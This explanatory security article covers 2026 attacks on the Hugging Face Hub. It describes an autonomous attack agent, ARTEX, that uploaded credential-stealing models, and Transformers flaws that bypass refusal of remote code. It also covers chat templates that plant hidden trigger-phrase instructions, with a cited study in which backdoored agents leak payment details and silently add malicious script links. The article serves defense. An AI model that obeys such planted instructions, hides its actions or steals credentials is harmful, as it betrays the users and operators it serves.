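In July 2026, an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the machines that process datasets for the Hub, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion, stealing credentials and gaining access to a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the attacker in and found no evidence that anyone had altered the Hub's public models.

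## The 2026 campaigns and what they mean for agents

Four months after the July breach, another AI agent built malicious models and uploaded them to the Hub. Also in 2026, attackers hid instructions for agents in chat templates and copied a well-known company's model page. These attacks rely on different mistakes by the victim, so a defense that stops one may not stop another.

### An agent that stole its own keys

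JFrog traced the agent-built models to ARTEX, an AI agent built to attack computer systems, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). On 24 November, a new account published a supposed Llama model named llama-3.2-1b-tuned. Its configuration file pointed the Transformers library to Python files containing the payload. Loading the model with remote code allowed would run those files before the library read any weights.

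The repository also had the payload in two pickle files, and its chat template contained a sandbox escape meant to run code. PyTorch's restricted loading blocks the pickle files, and Transformers' template sandbox blocks the escape. Some other model servers process templates without a sandbox and would have been exposed.

The payload collected environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to a program. Developers often keep passwords and keys there to avoid writing them into their code. The payload also took any service token for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Programs use these tokens to prove their identity to Kubernetes. The payload then uploaded everything to one of the attacker's repositories on the Hub, using an access token included in its code. A machine that downloads models from the Hub has to be able to reach it,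 so a firewall that only blocked unknown addresses would not have stopped the theft.

The model first stole data from the machine that had built it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, ARTEX tested the model on itself and sent its own OpenAI key, database password and task list to the Hub. The leaked data showed that the agent was also running a phishing server and a pool of relays through home internet connections. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

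Whether ARTEX is a criminal's tool or a tester's, it held the same kinds of secrets as an ordinary agent. An agent that uses a paid service for its main language model needs a key, and one that keeps its memory in a database usually needs a password. If the agent loads a malicious embedding model in the same process, the payload can read both. The attacker could then run up charges on the key and, if the database accepts outside connections, read or change what the agent has stored. The damage from a stolen Kubernetes token depends on the permissions the operator gave it.

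Five hours after the first upload, the same account, now renamed, published mistral-7b-utterance. This model had no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and the Hub showed no warning. Its payload searched for stored models and for the settings of several databases and a messaging system, so the attacker may have been targeting one particular model-serving platform.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Only two held the supposed models. Nine were malformed repositories for testing how a program loads a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a model. The other two were for collecting stolen data. JFrog found no data from an outside victim.

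### When refusing remote code was not enough

Refusing remote code is the obvious defense against the Python files in the ARTEX models, but for about six months an attacker could bypass that refusal in some installations of Transformers. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, which arose from a combination of two features of the library.

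When Transformers read a model's configuration file, it copied almost every setting into the running program, including internal ones that no outside file should control. One of these settings selects the code for the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates the words in a text to one another. If the setting contained the name of a Hub repository, Transformers downloaded a Python package from that repository and ran it without checking whether the user had refused remote code. The model could then load normally.

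The malicious code was in a second repository, so a scan of the model's own folder would have found only an odd line of configuration. Even if the model had been frozen at a reviewed version, the code in the other repository could still have changed.

According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had installed the optional kernels package. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42943 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. The narrower range is more credible because Pluto Security found the flaw and traced it to a change in version 4.56.0. Both sources list version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, as fixed.

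Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions while the flaw was open. The kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period. That figure is a better guide to how many installations were exposed, although one download can end up on many machines. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack but does not describe anyone using it against real victims.

Many operators learned of the flaw late. The release notes for version 5.3.0 mentioned a "security vulnerability" among routine fixes, and the public vulnerability record appeared 81 days later. People were still downloading vulnerable versions 7 to 8 million times a week at that point.

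A second flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-5241*, had a similar effect. It affected LightGlue, a model for matching points between images, in Transformers 5.2.0. The attacker's configuration file could set `trust_remote_code`, and the library used that value instead of the user's refusal when it loaded a component of the model. Refusing remote code is still worthwhile, but these flaws are a good reason to keep valuable credentials out of the process that loads a model.

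### Instructions in a chat template

An attacker can also use a model to direct an agent without running any code when the model loads. A harmful chat template adds instructions to the text the model reads before each reply, and the user never sees them in the chat window. A sandbox wouldn't normally block this, because the template only handles text. If the model follows the instructions and has tools, the agent does the damage with its own permissions.

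*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), by Düzgün, a researcher at the security project Malspark, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub. The scan found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. It looked for harmful templates and hidden data, so its result isn't comparable with the earlier counts of models containing malicious code.

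Three of the five were identical copies of a small Qwen model from an account called timdedid, which advertised them for cybersecurity work. When a message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script through PowerShell and run it out of sight. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports a total of 482 downloads for the three models. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The instruction could only work on an agent with access to PowerShell, and the download count doesn't show how many such agents used the models.

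The other two models came from an account called Mir2k and hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. A GGUF file begins with a table that lists where each block of weights starts and ends. Programs that run the model read only those blocks, so Mir2k could add the trojan after the last one without affecting the model. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take screenshots and mine cryptocurrency. Antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

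Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. The new ones contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a PowerShell command. If the user pasted the command into PowerShell, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. People who had downloaded the models earlier had the trojan on their disks but not the template that would lead them to run it.

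The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is too high because, as he explains, the Hub counts downloads rather than people, and some downloaders had the clean template or never ran the command.

Malspark found all five models still online on 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, by which time the count had reached 2,807. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) confirmed the removal on 29 November but found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama, another library of models for home use, with 173 downloads. Its fingerprint exactly matched that of the malicious file. Disabling a repository also does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

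### How often models follow the hidden instructions

The timdedid attack closely resembles one that Fogel, Cohen and colleagues had already tested in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026). They changed the templates of 18 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters so that each template added an instruction only when the user's message contained a chosen phrase. They compared clean and altered templates, with and without the phrase, using 500 questions for each combination.

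In the first test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the phrase in the prompt, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Qwen3-4B still answered 68% of the questions correctly, while Llama-3.1-70B got almost all of them wrong. Without the phrase, the altered template made almost no difference, so a developer who tried the model before using it would probably have noticed nothing.

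The researchers then gave altered models to agents. One agent controlled a web browser and had to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials, when the payment form appeared, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. A second agent wrote web applications. After the developer asked it to "make it production ready", it added a link to the attacker's script and did not mention the link in its explanation. The script could steal login data from anyone who opened the application.

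These demonstrations used few trials, but the team also ran larger tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. The hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, compared with less than 1% without the trigger phrase. Qwen3-8B followed it in 19% of cases. The researchers don't attribute this to better safety, because the model often focused on the user's task or reached its output limit while still reasoning.

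On a second set of tasks, one defense cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any of its legitimate tasks. Fogel and colleagues' claim that the attack bypassed every defense they tested is therefore slightly too strong. The other defenses barely helped. They mark or filter text from users, websites and tools, while the template puts its instruction in the position reserved for the operator's instructions.

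The Hub's scanners did not catch the altered models either. The researchers uploaded several and published a screenshot showing that the scan of one had finished without warnings. They had told Hugging Face about the problem in June 2025, and it replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system. The developer of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, answered that users are responsible for the models they download. Malspark found attackers using the method 17 months later.

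### The fake OpenAI repository

Some attackers persuade people to run a script instead of tampering with the model file. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) explains that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to the real documentation. The main addition was an instruction to download the repository and run one of two files.

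The Python file printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. That command started a series of downloads, ending with a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys used to log in to other computers. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository. The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux or a Mac, the script failed without showing an error.

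The repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strong for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatically created accounts. HiddenLayer gives no such breakdown for the downloads, but whoever bought or automated the likes could have inflated the downloads too. Pluto Security nevertheless cites the 244,000 downloads as proof that malicious models can reach a mass audience, although the number of people who ran the script is unknown.

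Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories from another account, most of them named after variants of popular open models.

HiddenLayer does not describe an agent falling for the fake. Many agents run on Linux servers, where the script would have done nothing. But an agent asked to install a privacy filter may search the Hub, prefer the most popular result and follow its setup instructions. An attacker can fake the popularity and write the instructions, and a Linux version of the script would not be hard to make.

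### Matching defenses to attacks

Each common defense covers only some of these attacks:

| Defense | Code that runs on loading | Instructions in a template | Script in a fake repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using only safetensors weights | Stops pickle payloads but not Python files | No protection | No protection |
| Refusing remote code, with Transformers up to date | Stops the repository's Python files, unless there is another flaw | No protection | No protection |
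| Pinning a reviewed version | Stops later changes to the repository | Stops later changes to the template | Helps only if the reviewer notices the fake |
| Reading the template or supplying a trusted one | No protection from pickle or Python files | Removes the harmful instructions | No protection |
| Loading models in an isolated process without credentials | Limits what the payload can steal | Little protection if the agent's tools run elsewhere | Limits the theft if the script runs there too |

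Safetensors would have prevented Mir2k's method of hiding the trojan, because the safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end. Switching formats would not have removed the harmful template, since models stored as safetensors keep their templates in a separate file.

Pinning a model means always downloading one exact version. Anyone who had pinned Mir2k's first version would have kept the clean template, but also the hidden trojan. How well pinning protects users therefore depends on how well the version was reviewed beforehand. Pinning also can't prevent changes to code fetched from outside the repository, such as the code the fake OpenAI script downloaded.

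A template is readable text, so an operator can compare it with the one the model's original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. But many organizations change templates for good reasons, and a comparison flags those changes too. Automatic searches for suspicious patterns produce fewer false alarms, but an attacker can disguise the malicious instructions. A simpler option is to ignore the supplied template and use a reviewed one, which programs such as llama.cpp allow. The operator still has to repeat the review when the model changes.

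Isolation gives the broadest protection against code that runs when a model loads because it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. Pluto Security recommends loading models in a container with no credentials and no outbound network access. The operator can download the files beforehand. If the loading process must reach the Hub, ThreatRoundup advises allowing downloads but blocking uploads, which would have stopped the ARTEX payload from sending out the data it collected.

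The arrangement works best if the model runs in one process and the agent's tools and passwords are in another. Even then, a harmful template can cause damage, because the agent acts on the model's output with its own permissions, so operators also have to limit the agent's tools. An agent that only summarizes documents doesn't need PowerShell. An agent that does need PowerShell can run on a disposable virtual machine without access to real accounts.

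OWASP recommends most of these measures for ASI04. It advises operators to keep an inventory of AI components, accept them only from approved and verified sources, pin them by version and content fingerprint, and run sensitive agents in sandboxes with strict network limits. It also recommends having an emergency way to disable a compromised component everywhere at once. That would have helped anyone with a copy of the Mir2k or timdedid models, because Hugging Face could not delete the models from their machines.

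Verifying the source works well against impersonation. If an operator accepts Privacy Filter only from OpenAI's own account, a copy from Open-OSS fails the check however popular it looks. It is less useful for GGUF files, because volunteers produce many of them from the original developers' weights. Fogel and colleagues note that these files carry no signatures or record of how they were made. Even a valid signature would only identify the publisher, and timdedid could have signed its own models.
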